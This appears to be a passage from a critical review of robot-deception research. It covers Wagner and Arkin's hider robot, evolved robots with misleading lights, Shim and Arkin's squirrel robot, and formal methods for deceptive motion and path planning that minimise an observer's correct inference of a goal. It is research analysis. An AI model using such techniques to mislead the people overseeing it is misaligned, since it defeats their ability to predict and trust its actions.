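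The prediction uses a Bayesian network, a model of causes and effects with probabilities attached, which a program can use to infer a cause from evidence. Here the cause is the robot's position, and the evidence is the heat, sound and tracks it produces. If all three appear on the right, the network gives a 93.1 percent probability that the robot is in the right corridor and a 3.45 percent probability for each of the other corridors.

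These figures would result if no corridor were favoured beforehand and each sign were three times as likely to appear in the robot's corridor as in either of the others. Three signs that agree would then favour the right-hand corridor by 27 to 1 over each alternative. On the same assumptions, one sign would give a probability of 60 percent and two signs 82 percent, so the first false sign raises the probability the most.

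The program multiplies the mark's payoffs by these probabilities. Finding the robot on the right, originally worth 10, is now worth 9.3, and finding it on the left is worth 0.3. At first Wagner and Arkin compared the predicted and induced matrices cell by cell, but this gave equal weight to differences that would not change the mark's choice. They switched to comparing the average value of each search across all the places the robot might be. Here the average is about 2.9 for searching right and about -3.1 for searching left.

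The network uses one variable for both the robot's location and the corridor the mark will search. This works only if the mark believes the evidence and follows it. A wary soldier might think the tracks are fake, and a wary robot might expect him to think so. Wagner and Arkin point out that this reasoning can continue indefinitely, with each side allowing for what the other knows, but their network stops at the first step.

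### A thousand random games

To test how useful the rule is, Wagner and Arkin filled 1,000 outcome matrices with random payoffs and had two simulated agents choose between two unnamed actions in each. In the control condition, both agents chose the action with the best payoff for themselves. In the "perfect deception" condition, whenever the rule returned yes, the mark chose its action from the induced matrix while the deceiver chose from the true one. In a third condition, the deception worked 80 percent of the time, and the mark used the true matrix when it failed.

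The rule selected 19.1 percent of the matrices, or 191 games. The deceiver's average payoff was significantly higher in both deception conditions than in the control (p < 0.01), and all of the gain came from those games. The same percentage appeared in 2009, when the threshold for interdependence was higher. A lower threshold selects more games, so the figure in the 2011 paper probably still comes from the 2009 threshold.

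Wagner and Arkin admit that the experiment may look trivial, but argue that nobody knew how large the benefit of deception would be, how often an agent would have to deceive to get it, or how fast it would shrink when deception sometimes failed. Those questions are reasonable, but the simulation assumes that the deception works. The deceiver sends no signal and makes no prediction about the mark, and in the perfect condition the mark always acts on false payoffs.

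The experiment also does not compare the rule with deceiving in all 1,000 games or in 191 games picked at random, either of which might have gained the agent as much or more. Without that comparison, the results show that successful deception benefits the agent, but not that the rule finds the right occasions for it. Deceiving carries no penalty in the simulation, although the two researchers had warned in 2009 that people may consider a robot unreliable if it deceives too often.

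### Hide-and-seek against eight kinds of seeker

The second simulation tested the method for choosing a signal. Wagner and Arkin built a three-corridor setting in MissionLab, a software package for specifying and simulating robot missions. The hider picked a corridor at random, left a false signal and hid. The seeker could search only one corridor. If it chose the wrong one, the deception counted as a success.

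Hide-and-seek does not test the rule about when to deceive, because finding the hider always helps the seeker as much as it hurts the hider. In the two-corridor version, interdependence is 1 and correspondence is -1, the most extreme case possible, so the program's first step always returns a yes.

The seeker came in eight types, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including one with no sensors. Before hiding, the hider could ask the seeker up to three yes-or-no questions, one about each sensor. It used the answers to choose a signal that the seeker could perceive, since a seeker without vision can't see tracks. The hider succeeded in 78 percent of runs when it asked no questions and 95 percent when it asked all three.

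Wagner and Arkin report 30 runs for each number of questions, but the total must be higher, because no whole number of runs out of 30 rounds to 78 or 95 percent. Their confidence intervals, from ±5 points with no questions to ±3 points with three, fit about 240 runs, which would be 30 for each type of seeker. With only 30 runs, the interval around 78 percent would be about ±15 points, and the improvement would be far less certain.

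Much of the improvement follows from the design. Suppose that a seeker always follows a signal it can perceive and otherwise guesses, and that the eight seeker types are equally common. A hider that picks one of the three kinds of signal at random will match the seeker's sensors half the time and should escape in about 83 percent of runs. A hider that knows every seeker's sensors will fail only when a seeker with no sensors guesses correctly, so it should escape in about 96 percent. The reported 95 percent is therefore about the highest score possible in this game.

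The experiment supports the claim that knowing the mark helps, but "knowing the mark" here means having the answers to three yes-or-no questions about its hardware. Wagner and Arkin conclude that their results link theory of mind to success in deception, but the results show this only for what another agent can perceive. The hider had no information about what a particular seeker expected or suspected, which is the kind of knowledge Dudley Clarke's planners in Cairo lacked when their first deception went wrong.

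In this simulation, seekers with one sensor were significantly easier to fool than seekers with none, although a military rule holds that a target with more sources of information is harder to deceive. The hider escaped seekers without sensors about 66 percent of the time, as guessing would predict. Its success tended to rise further as seekers gained more sensors, although the difference between one sensor and two was not significant. Extra sensors did not protect the seeker, because the procedure includes no genuine trace of the hider for them to detect, so each one added another way to receive a false signal.

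### Two robots and three coloured markers

The trials with physical robots added noise. Wagner and Arkin used two WowWee Rovios, each with a webcam. A robot usually knocked over some of the blue, red and green markers on its way to a hiding place, and the pattern of fallen markers stood in for muddy tracks.

Each robot first drove to every hiding place 10 times and recorded which markers stayed up. On the way to the centre, the hider knocked over the red marker all 10 times, but the seeker did so only 5 times. The hider was therefore planning its deception from its own experience, which only roughly matched the seeker's.

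Wagner and Arkin present one calculation as the hider's reasoning, but its numbers follow from the seeker's record. They say that if only the red marker has fallen, the hider is in the centre with a probability of 94 percent and on the left with 6 percent. The hider's own record gives about 85 percent for the centre, 9 for the left and 6 for the right. The centre is the most likely location either way, but a real deceiver would not have had access to the seeker's figures.

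The hider sent a false signal by driving towards one hiding place, knocking over its markers, and then changing course. Georgia Tech's September 2010 press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, reported that the hider deceived the seeker in 75 percent of the 20 trials.

That figure is weak evidence on its own, because a seeker guessing at random would miss the hider in about 13 of 20 trials, and in 15 or more almost 30 percent of the time. The paper's breakdown of the trials is much more convincing. The hider produced the wrong pattern of markers in 7 trials, which included all 5 failures. In the other 13 trials, the pattern was right and the seeker always went to the wrong place. Random guessing would produce 13 misses in a row only about once in 200 attempts.

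The failures came from driving errors. In three of them, the hider accidentally knocked over a marker that gave away its real position. In the other two, it tried to signal that it was in the centre but missed every marker. In the seeker's record, a full row of standing markers corresponds to the right-hand hiding place, so a hider on the right that knocked nothing over would have led the seeker straight to it. This problem could not arise in the simulation, where the hider's chosen signal always appeared.

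Georgia Tech also said the results apply to both robot-robot and human-robot interaction because the researchers had studied deception from a general perspective, but every seeker in the experiments was a robot. In the same announcement, Arkin called for discussion of what regulations or guidelines should apply. Eight years later, he complained that researchers still had none.

### The weak mark

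Whether a deception works depends on the mark as well as the deceiver. Wagner and Arkin saw this as a basic problem for their experiments, since a high success rate might show only that the mark was easy to fool. They took three precautions. They made every encounter one-shot so that the experiment would not become a contest between two learning programs. They used several types of seeker so that no single trick would beat them all. They also left out a control algorithm because, without agreed metrics, beating one might have shown only that the control was weak. They described the experiments as a way to investigate deception, not to demonstrate how well their algorithm deceives.

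Even with the precautions, all eight seekers in the simulation trust whatever they perceive and differ only in how much they perceive. Varying their sensors tests whether the hider can match its signal to the seeker, but not whether the signal would fool a suspicious one.

The researchers had a good reason to omit a control if it would have been a rival deception algorithm, since there was no respected one to use. That reason is less persuasive for simpler comparisons. They could have tested a hider that left no signal, or one that left a signal in a random corridor, without needing an agreed measure of deception. The condition with no questions comes closest to a baseline, but even there the hider was using the algorithm.

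Game theory provides another baseline for the hider's success rate. A hider that picks one of three corridors at random and leaves no trace will escape two times in three, whatever the seeker does. A seeker that ignores all signals and searches at random can limit any hider to the same rate. A hider can therefore exceed 67 percent only if the seeker believes its signals, so the 95 percent success rate in the simulation reflects the seeker's credulity as much as the hider's skill.

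A seeker that understood the trick could rule out the corridor the hider's signal points to, because the hider is never there, and choose between the other two. It would then find the hider half the time, which is more often than if the hider had left no signal. To counter such a seeker, the hider would sometimes have to leave a signal in its real corridor. The program can't produce this double bluff because its list contains only false signals.

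### One encounter, supplied signals and an honest seeker

This weakness doesn't show when the robots meet only once. A seeker that met the hider several times could notice that the tracks always led to an empty corridor. The hider would then need to track how far the seeker still believed its signals, which its partner model does not represent. Wagner and Arkin's earlier method updated partner models after each interaction, but they acknowledge that it worked only for partners whose characteristics stay the same. It would therefore not work for a seeker that grows suspicious.

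The idea of making tracks also came from the researchers. In the simulation, they supplied three kinds of signal and the places where the hider could put them. The physical robot learned more for itself, working out from experience which pattern of fallen markers went with which hiding place, but the researchers had set up the markers, chosen fallen markers as the evidence, and programmed the robot to drive towards one place and turn off to another. Wagner and Arkin say it remains an open question how a deceiver could learn to act deceitfully.

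The researchers also supplied the payoffs. At the overrun base, a robot would have to work out what its capture was worth to the attackers before it could fill in an outcome matrix. In Wagner and Arkin's 2008 work, the toxic-spill robot built its matrix by counting victims and hazards and putting the numbers into a formula the researchers had written. They argued that the exact values often matter less than which action has the higher payoff. That is reasonable for choosing a corridor, where any payoffs that favour finding the robot will do, but less true of the rule for when to deceive, because changing the payoffs by a few points can move a game of chicken or trust across the threshold.

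The hider learned about the seeker by asking it questions, which the robots exchanged as strings of bytes. The seeker always answered truthfully, which an enemy soldier would not do. Wagner and Arkin used the questions only as a convenient way to give the hider information. They suggest that in a realistic application the hider might look at the seeker and recognise a camera, a microphone or an infrared sensor. But an enemy could fit a dummy camera or conceal a real one. If a seeker with only an infrared sensor deceived the hider into thinking it relied on vision, the hider would lay tracks that the seeker could not see, and the seeker would again have to guess where the hider was.

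## Can a robot deceive without modelling the one it deceives?

Wagner and Arkin's hider robot chose its signal by predicting how the seeker would interpret it. Other robots mislead without predicting anything. Some developed this behavior through simulated evolution, and others follow a rule that a programmer copied from squirrels or birds. Whether these robots count as deceivers depends on the definition of deception, which also affects what a theory of robot deception could explain.

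### Robots that evolved to mislead their neighbours

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, bred colonies of ten robots in a computer simulation. Each robot had two tracks, a camera with an all-round view and a ring that could glow blue. The robots foraged in a square arena three metres wide, with food towards one corner and poison towards the opposite one. Both gave off red light visible everywhere, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each, which was grey for food and black for poison.

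A trial lasted one minute, divided into 1,200 steps. A robot gained a point for every step at the food and lost a point for every step at the poison. Glowing blue did not directly affect its score, but the light could attract other robots. Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, so a robot that glowed there might lose its place to another.

Each robot's controller had ten inputs, which registered red and blue light in four directions and recent contact with food or poison. These connected directly to three outputs, one for each track and one for the blue light. The strengths of the 30 connections made up the robot's entire genome. The robot's only memory was a fading trace of its last contact with food or poison, so it could not have stored a description of another robot.

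The researchers started with random genomes and ran 500 generations of 100 colonies each. They compared four conditions and repeated each 20 times. A colony's robots were either clones or unrelated, and the parents of the next generation were either the best 20 percent of individual robots or robots drawn from the best 20 percent of colonies.

In three of the four conditions, colonies with working lights scored higher than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. Clones selected as whole colonies evolved one of two opposite codes. In 12 repetitions they lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Colonies using the food code averaged a higher score, 260 compared with 197 for the poison code.

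The exception was the condition with unrelated robots and individual selection. In all 20 repetitions these robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of them robots were still attracted to blue light. The colonies did worse than colonies with no working lights. Floreano and colleagues call the robots' behaviour deceptive. At the end of the experiments they put evolved genomes into physical robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

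Shim and Arkin later summarised the finding by saying that dissimilar robots evolved deceptive signals, but this leaves out half of the condition. Unrelated robots selected by colony evolved helpful signals. Deception appeared only when a robot competed with its neighbours and shared no genes with them. This fits Wagner and Arkin's view that deception benefits the deceiver when interests conflict, although here nobody wrote the conflict into an outcome matrix. When each robot's interest instead matches the group's welfare, a swarm does its assigned task better, according to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*.

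Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots came to follow a misleading light in two stages. In the first generations robots flashed at random, but as they learned to gather at the food, more of the light came from there, and approaching it helped robots find food. Once most robots were attracted to blue light, one that lit up elsewhere could draw its rivals away. The random flashing thus had the same effect as the true messages in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, though nobody planned it.

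Two observations support this explanation. Robots forced to flash at random also evolved an attraction to blue light. In the deceptive colonies, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if the light had become a worse guide. Wagner and Arkin's seekers never adjusted to being deceived, whereas these robots did, though only over many generations.

### From false signals to missing ones

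Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at the same situation of unrelated robots and individual selection. They wanted to know how much the blue light revealed about the food. At each step before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its camera view from most to least blue light and noted which rank contained the food. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of time that the food lay in each rank, the uncertainty is

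H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

and the information in the light is

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4.

I is 0 when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 when it is always in the same rank.

The information rose to 0.12 by generation 16, as robots learned to stay at the food while still flashing at random. It then fell steeply until about generation 46, because robots lit up less, especially near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 percent lit up there more than half the time, and on average robots were still slightly attracted to blue light.

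Mitri and colleagues explain why the information in the light never fell to zero. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less. A robot that lit up at the food then attracted fewer rivals and lost little by doing so, which weakened selection against lighting up.

Mitri and colleagues write that the robots "conceal" or suppress information, although the behaviour is close to what the same laboratory had called deceptive two years earlier. National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* returned to the stronger word in its headline. The two descriptions apply to different parts of one strategy. Lighting up where there is no food is showing the false, which fits Bond and Robinson's "false communication" fairly well. Staying dark where there is food is hiding the real, and it hardly fits their definition because a dark robot communicates nothing.

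*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) used groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each level. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliable their signals became (a correlation of 0.58). Unrelated robots that could see blue light scored lower than those that could not, which suggests that the signals did some harm to the robots they deceived.

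The study also shows that counting signals is not enough. Populations that lit up more often performed better when the robots were clones but worse when they were unrelated. The reliability index is more useful. It is almost the same as the 2009 measure of information, and a researcher can calculate it without inspecting a robot's controller. But it can miss deception. If the brightest light always came from the side opposite the food, the index could still reach 1, because the light would perfectly predict the food's position to anyone who knew how to read it. A robot attracted to light would go the wrong way every time. The index therefore has to be combined with a measure of how the robots receiving the signal respond.

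### A robot that visits empty caches

Tree squirrels bury food in many places and return to check on it. Biologists reported in 2008 that when a possible thief is nearby, a squirrel visits several empty sites instead. Shim and Arkin, in *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (2012), turned this into a program for a simulated robot with three full caches and three empty ones.

The robot first wanders, picking up food and dropping it at caches chosen according to fixed probabilities. Once one cache holds enough food, the robot starts to patrol. The more food a cache holds, the more likely the robot is to visit it next, and it stays one second for each item. With caches of 10, 1 and 1 items, a robot leaving one of the small caches goes to the large one about nine times in ten. When it detects the competitor, it visits the empty sites instead, with equal probability. Shim and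 Arkin chose equal probabilities because nobody had recorded how real squirrels divide such visits.

The competitor wanders until it sees the squirrel robot, then times how long the robot stays in one place. If the stop is longer than a threshold the researchers set, the competitor goes there to steal.

In 30 runs with the deceptive patrol, the competitor took an average of 10.4 minutes to find a real cache and begin stealing. In 30 runs without it, the average was 7.69 minutes (p = 0.0009). Deception delayed the theft by about 2.7 minutes, or 35 percent.

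The difference is reliable, but its cause is unclear. A robot that switches to empty sites stops leading the competitor to the food (hiding the real) and also gives it a false lead (showing the false). The comparison robot kept visiting full caches in plain view. A squirrel robot that stood still whenever it saw the competitor might have delayed the theft just as long. Without a test of this kind, the experiment cannot separate the benefits of the two effects.

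In *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (2014), Shim and Arkin repeated the test with two physical robots, two full caches and three empty ones. The competitor treated any stop of more than three seconds as a sign of food. They varied the time limit from one to ten minutes and ran each condition five times at each limit.

| Time limit (minutes) | Thefts with deception (of 5) | Thefts without deception (of 5) |
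|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 to 10 | 5 at every limit | 5 at every limit |

Deception made a difference only at three and four minutes. The gap is largest at three minutes, but even there chance alone would favour the deceptive robot this strongly about one time in 12. Shim and Arkin fitted a curve to each set of results and concluded that deception roughly doubled the time constant, from 1.1 minutes to 2.2. The data support the direction of that comparison, but the report prints the two fitted equations under the wrong headings, which would mean that deception helps the thief. The physical trials confirm that the program runs on real machines, but the evidence that it delays theft comes mostly from the simulation.

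The squirrel robot has no model of its competitor. It detects a competitor by its colour and changes its route, and it would do the same for a competitor that had different sensors or had already found the food. The trick works because the competitor is programmed to treat a long stop as a sign of food. Shim and Arkin knew this because they had programmed the competitor too, but the squirrel robot has no representation of that rule.

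### When a weak bird should bluff

Arabian babblers, birds that live in the Israeli desert, gather in mobs to harass a predator until it gives up. *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Davis, 2012) simulated this behaviour with possible military uses in mind. Joining a mob is dangerous for a weak bird because the predator can easily catch it.

The simulation drew on the handicap principle, which the biologists Amotz and Avishag Zahavi proposed to explain why animals' signals are often honest. A signal of strength is believable if producing it is such a burden that a weak animal cannot fake it. Arkin explains that the original principle required all signals to be honest when the burden was great enough, but Johnstone and Grafen argued in 1993 that a system of signals can remain stable with some bluffing.

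In the simulation, bluffing worked best when it brought the mob up to the smallest size that would make the predator leave. Suppose a predator gives up when it faces six birds. If five strong birds are mobbing it, a weak sixth can join and drive it away, and no bird dies. If only three strong birds are mobbing it, a weak fourth endangers itself without driving the predator away. For smaller mobs, Arkin reports that complete honesty gave the lowest mortality because the penalty for bluffing was high. When Davis and Arkin lowered the penalty, some bluffing could reduce mortality even when the predator attacked.

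A robot that bluffed only at the right moment would need to know how many others had joined and how many the predator would tolerate. The second number is a fact about the predator being deceived, but a single threshold contains far less information than a partner model.

The babblers' bluff also helps the honest birds, because it misleads an outsider. In Floreano's experiment, the foraging robots misled members of their own colony, which lowered the colonies' scores. An army that let its robots compete individually for fuel or charging points could therefore end up with robots that mislead one another.

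It is less clear how false the weak bird's signal is. The bird really does add one to the mob, which matters if the predator leaves because of the number of birds. The signal is false only about the bird's strength, and it deceives the predator to the extent that the predator would have attacked had it known the bird was weak.

### Function or intention

Shim and Arkin quote two kinds of definition in their squirrel papers. The psychologist Aldert Vrij's definition requires a deliberate attempt to create "a belief that the communicator considers to be untrue". Bond and Robinson's definition requires only a false signal and a benefit, and Shim and Arkin adopt it because it is simpler.

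The misleading light, the visits to empty caches and the weak bird's bluff all count as deception under Bond and Robinson's functional definition, but none does under Vrij's. The foraging robots have no beliefs about their lights. The squirrel robot comes closer, because its program distinguishes full sites from empty ones, but the program contains nothing about what the competitor will conclude.

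*After 150 years of watching*, an article on using robots to study animal behaviour, offers a good argument for the functional view. Floreano's experiment suggests that very simple systems can show functionally deceptive behaviour, so researchers should compare how complex a deception is, or in how many contexts it works, as well as whether it occurs. A functional definition allows that comparison because it puts the robot, the squirrel and the chimpanzee on one scale. It also relies on things a researcher can observe, such as the time a competitor loses by driving to an empty cache, which is the same whether or not the other robot foresaw it.

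A functional definition can distinguish deception from a lucky fault, such as the battery gauge that reads too low, by using biologists' account of signals. Mitri and colleagues define a signal as something that evolved because of its effect on others and that works because the others' response evolved too. The random flashes of the first generations were therefore not signals, even though they guided other robots to food. The faulty gauge is not a signal either, because the benefit is not why it reads low.

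That answer works well for evolved robots, but it adds a requirement about the behaviour's history to the definition. For programmed robots, that history includes a human intention. The squirrel robot visits empty caches because Shim and Arkin wanted it to mislead a competitor. Roboticists who choose this kind of functional definition to avoid questions about the robot's intentions therefore face the same questions about its designers.

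The best reason to require intention is that it predicts what a deceiver will do next. Shim and Arkin retell the story of a chimpanzee that pretended its arm was stuck in the bars of its cage, then leaped on the zookeeper who came to help. If the chimpanzee meant to lure the keeper, one would expect it to drop the act if the keeper walked away, and perhaps to try something else. The squirrel robot will keep visiting empty caches even if its competitor ignores them. Researchers could test for this difference by changing how the target responds. For example, they might make the competitor's response depend on how often the squirrel robot returns to a site, then see whether the squirrel robot adapts. None of these experiments included such a test within a robot's lifetime.

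Wagner and Arkin mention the argument that deception indicates theory of mind, and Shim and Arkin apply it to people in their 2014 report. This argument also needs an intention-based definition. It fails under Bond and Robinson's definition, because a controller with 30 connections can deceive in their sense. Researchers who use that definition to identify deception cannot treat deception as evidence that a robot understands other minds.

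A theory that requires intention excludes cases that matter in practice. A team of robots that follows false signals fails at its task whatever produced them. In *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan study how planted robots, or shills, can misdirect a team of robots, partly so that engineers can develop defences. Those defences would have to work against robots that follow a fixed routine as well as robots that plan.

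Under the intention-based view, whether a robot deceives also depends on its internal program, which the mark usually cannot inspect. Wagner and Arkin's hider would be the strongest candidate for deception among the robots described so far. Whether predicting a signal's effect counts as intending a false belief depends on what intention means in a machine, which computer scientists have tried to define formally.

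## How is deception defined mathematically for autonomous agents?

To deceive, a robot needs a quantity that its program can raise or lower. For this quantity, most formal definitions use an observer's error about where the robot is going, and leave out the robot's intention. A 2023 definition requires both an intention and a false belief.

### Negotiators, liars and evaders

Around 1990, Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied software agents that negotiate over who does which task. In one of their examples, agents declare which letters they have to deliver and then divide the work. An agent can gain by hiding a letter or by declaring one that does not exist, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein looked for negotiation rules that make such lies unprofitable. Deception is easy to define here because every agent makes an explicit declaration, and a lie is a declaration that does not match the letters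 the agent actually has.

Castelfranchi argued in *Artificial Liars* (2000) that computers would necessarily deceive people and one another. Control theorists began studying deception through pursuit-evasion games such as Yavin's, in which a player's information about the opponent can be false or interrupted. Later work in this area includes Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu's 2021 game of persistent robot deception.

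These games have an obvious measure of success, since the evader either escapes or doesn't. Success is less obvious when a robot only has to keep its destination secret, so researchers had to model what someone watching it would infer.

### Inferring a goal from movement

When a robot arm swings left, people assume that it is reaching for the bottle on the left, because swinging left would be a poor way to reach the one on the right. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, turned this habit into a formula. Their observer expects efficient movement and asks how wasteful the robot's route would be for each possible goal G:

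P(G | route so far) = (1/Z) · exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here S is the start, Q is the robot's current position and C is the cost of the route so far. V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula treats all goals as equally likely beforehand.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0), with its true goal at (3, 4) and a false goal at (−3, 4), all in metres. Each goal is 5 m away, and cost is distance. The robot drives 2 m straight towards the false goal, to (−1.2, 1.6). It is now 3 m from the false goal and 4.84 m from the true one. This is still the shortest route to the false goal, but a route to the true goal would now total 6.84 m, which is 1.84 m longer than necessary. The weights are therefore exp(0) = 1 for the false goal and exp(−1.84) = 0.16 for the true one, so the observer gives the false goal a probability of 1/1.16,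 or about 86 percent.

The cost so far is the same for both goals and cancels out, so the observer's inference depends only on the start and the current position. The scale of the cost is arbitrary. In centimetres the waste would be 184, and the observer would be practically certain of the false goal. Dragan and her co-authors used squared velocity added up over time instead of distance, so their figures for this route would differ. Any cost still needs a scale that matches how quickly real people draw conclusions.

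### Exaggerating, switching and ambiguous paths

Dragan and colleagues call a motion deceptive if it makes the person watching think that the robot is heading somewhere other than its real goal. Their robot plans a path that keeps the probability of the actual goal, added up over the whole movement, as low as possible:

minimise ∫ P(actual goal | route up to time t) dt

With two goals, this is the same as making the false goal look as probable as possible, which produces an *exaggerating* path. In the worked example, the robot could drive 2 m due left, to (−2, 0), instead of straight at the false goal. This route is less efficient for reaching the false goal but even less efficient for reaching the true one, so the probability the observer assigns to the false goal rises from 86 percent to about 91 percent.

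A *switching* path makes each goal look likely in turn. Dragan and colleagues had the robot indicate the false goal for the first quarter of the time, the true one for the second, and so on. An *ambiguous* path keeps the probabilities of the two goals as close as possible. In the example, the robot would drive straight up the middle, with each goal at 50 percent, until it had to turn.

Strictly speaking, the ambiguous path falls outside their definition, because an observer who assigns each goal a 50 percent probability is unsure where the robot is going but does not believe it is going somewhere else.

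### Do people fall for it?

Dragan and colleagues derived the three strategies from deceptive paths that they asked six novices and a professional animator to draw for a dot on a screen. In the layouts with two goals, the novices exaggerated towards the wrong goal in 67 percent of cases, switched in 14 percent and stayed ambiguous in about 5 percent.

In the next study, 234 people recruited online each watched one video of the dot, guessed its goal and rated their confidence. The dot followed the model's exaggerating path, the animator's path, a novice's path or a straight line, and the video stopped at one of three moments. All three deceptive paths misled people more than the straight line did (p < 0.0001). The model's smooth curve revealed the true goal near the end, when 65 percent of its viewers chose correctly. The novice's path was the most misleading at that stage. It hovered around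 the wrong goal, a movement the model cannot produce.

Another 313 people each saw one of the three strategies, with the motion stopped at one of six moments. Exaggerating misled people most, followed by ambiguity and then switching. Many viewers of the ambiguous path were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one goal, although it was moving straight up the middle. An average near 50 percent can therefore come from confident people who disagree or from people who are uncertain, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

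The model also worked on a robot arm with seven joints reaching for one of two bottles. In a study with 120 online participants, the deceptive reach misled people far more often than the direct one. The people it fooled reasoned much as the formula assumes. One wrote that the opening move "seemed like an inefficient motion" for reaching the other bottle. When the arm changed course, some dismissed the change as, for instance, an adjustment of its angle.

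Twelve people played against the arm in person, trying to take the bottle it was reaching for before it got there. After two honest practice rounds, the arm deceived them. Seven players thought it did so intentionally, two thought a programmer had scripted the motion, and three thought the arm had to move that way. Players rated the robot higher as an adversary and trusted it less, and both changes remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the rise in engagement did not. The paper's discussion section also lists higher intelligence ratings as significant, but that test gave p = 0.11.

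### Meeting the same person again

One volunteer, asked to deceive with their own arm, pointed out that exaggeration would make an opponent suspicious. The last study by Dragan and colleagues supports this. In it, 51 participants each watched six movements, guessing the goal at the midpoint and then seeing where the dot ended up. On the first movement, exaggeration fooled everyone and the ambiguous path fooled about 40 percent. By the sixth, the ambiguous path fooled significantly more people than exaggeration did. When there are only two goals, anyone who realises that the robot always indicates the wrong one can work out the right one.

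Dragan and colleagues therefore treated repeated deception as a game in which the robot wins a point when its opponent guesses wrong and loses one when the opponent guesses right. The robot's best policy is to indicate the true or the false goal at random, with equal probability. No opponent can then guess right more than half the time in the long run. A third group saw a mixture of this kind, starting with an exaggerated movement, and guessed wrong significantly more often over the six rounds than either of the other groups.

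Part of that success comes from the particular sequence. The robot indicated the false goal in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, so a person who always trusted it would have been wrong four times out of six. In a long series the rate should fall towards one half, as Dragan and colleagues expect.

The experiment in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* had 20 rounds. Its algorithm mixes the three deceptive paths with an honest one, adds variants that turn back at the last moment, and makes a path less likely to recur soon after it has appeared. Thirty people watched this algorithm and 30 watched a purely random mixture. They moved a slider between the two targets throughout each round, and the researchers calculated

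error = (1/τ) ∫ |T − μ(t)| dt

where τ is the length of the round, T is the true target (0 or 1) and μ(t) is the slider's position. An error of 0 means the person was right throughout, and 1 means wrong throughout.

The algorithm's mean error was 0.57 in the first round. After that it stayed between 0.47 and 0.54, never significantly different from 0.5, the score of someone who leaves the slider in the middle. The researchers count uncertainty as deception, so by their definition the algorithm was still succeeding in round 20. By a definition that requires false belief, people were misled on average only in the first round, and afterwards they could infer little from the robot's movements. The researchers also report that their algorithm beat the random mixture in later rounds, but the table they cite shows a test against the fixed value of 0.5.

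### The last deceptive point

For Dragan's robot, deception is a matter of degree. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), drew a line between deceptive and truthful steps. Their example is a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations, watched by an enemy who will send an assassin once the destination is clear. The observer knows the map, the starting point and the possible goals, and does not expect to be deceived. For each goal, the observer calculates

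cost difference = (shortest distance from here to the goal) − (shortest distance from the start to the goal)

and considers the goal with the lowest figure the most probable. Dragan's formula reduces to the same comparison once the cost so far cancels, provided that both use distance as the cost.

A step is truthful if the true goal is more probable than every other goal, and otherwise it is deceptive, so a tie counts as deceptive. Masters and Sardina then measure a path's deceptiveness in three ways:

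- *Magnitude* applies to a single step. For showing the false, it is the probability of the leading false goal minus that of the true one, or about 0.73 in the worked example. For hiding the real, it is the observer's uncertainty, −Σ P log₂ P, although the published formula lacks the minus sign.
- *Density* is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps in the path.
- *Extent* is how much of the journey the robot has completed at its last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful.

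Density depends on the map as well as the path, because a finer grid divides the same truthful stretch into more steps. Extent does not have this problem, and Masters and Sardina concentrate on it. They also show that it has a limit. Let a be the distance from the start to the true goal, b the distance from the start to a false goal and c the distance between the goals. On the shortest route between the two goals, the observer's preference flips at a distance from the true goal of

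β = (c + a − b) / 2

and no deceptive point can lie closer than the smallest such value. In the worked example β is (6 + 5 − 5)/2, or 3 m, which puts the last deceptive point at (0, 4) at best. By then the robot has completed 2 m of its 5 m journey, however far it has driven. If the goals were only 2 m apart and still equally far from the start, it could keep up the deception to within 1 m.

The robot can reach (0, 4) by driving straight up the middle and then turning right, which takes 7 m, or by visiting the false goal first, which takes 11 m. Both routes have the same extent, but the longer one has a greater magnitude. The longer route also shows that the observer has no memory. After the robot has touched the false goal and driven 2 m away from it, to (−1, 4), the formula still assigns that goal a probability of 88 percent. Masters and Sardina note that a human would recognize the deception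 as soon as the robot failed to stop.

Four strategies were tested on 50 problems using maps from video games. The shortest paths had an average path cost of 215.9. Going to a false goal first raised the average to 375.2 and was deceptive at every point tested up to the limit. A search that discarded every truthful step was equally deceptive, with an average path cost of 248.7, 15 percent more than the shortest path. However, it took about 700 times as long to compute as the simpler strategies that aim for the last deceptive point. Storing the probabilities in advance would remove most of that delay on a familiar map.

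Both fully deceptive strategies were tested against the observer they were designed to deceive, so their perfect scores confirm the method but do not show that it would fool a person. The definition also counts many robots as deceptive when they are only taking the shortest path to their goal. At an early point, 78 percent of the shortest paths counted as deceptive, because the direct route to one goal often looks like a route to another.

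Masters and Sardina also describe a military version of hiding the real, from a 2005 experiment by Philip Root and colleagues. Drones had to scout a route for ground forces while the enemy watched them. The planning system sent them over every road that could carry military traffic as well as the chosen one, so the defenders couldn't tell from watching the drones which road to guard.

### Keeping a reward function private

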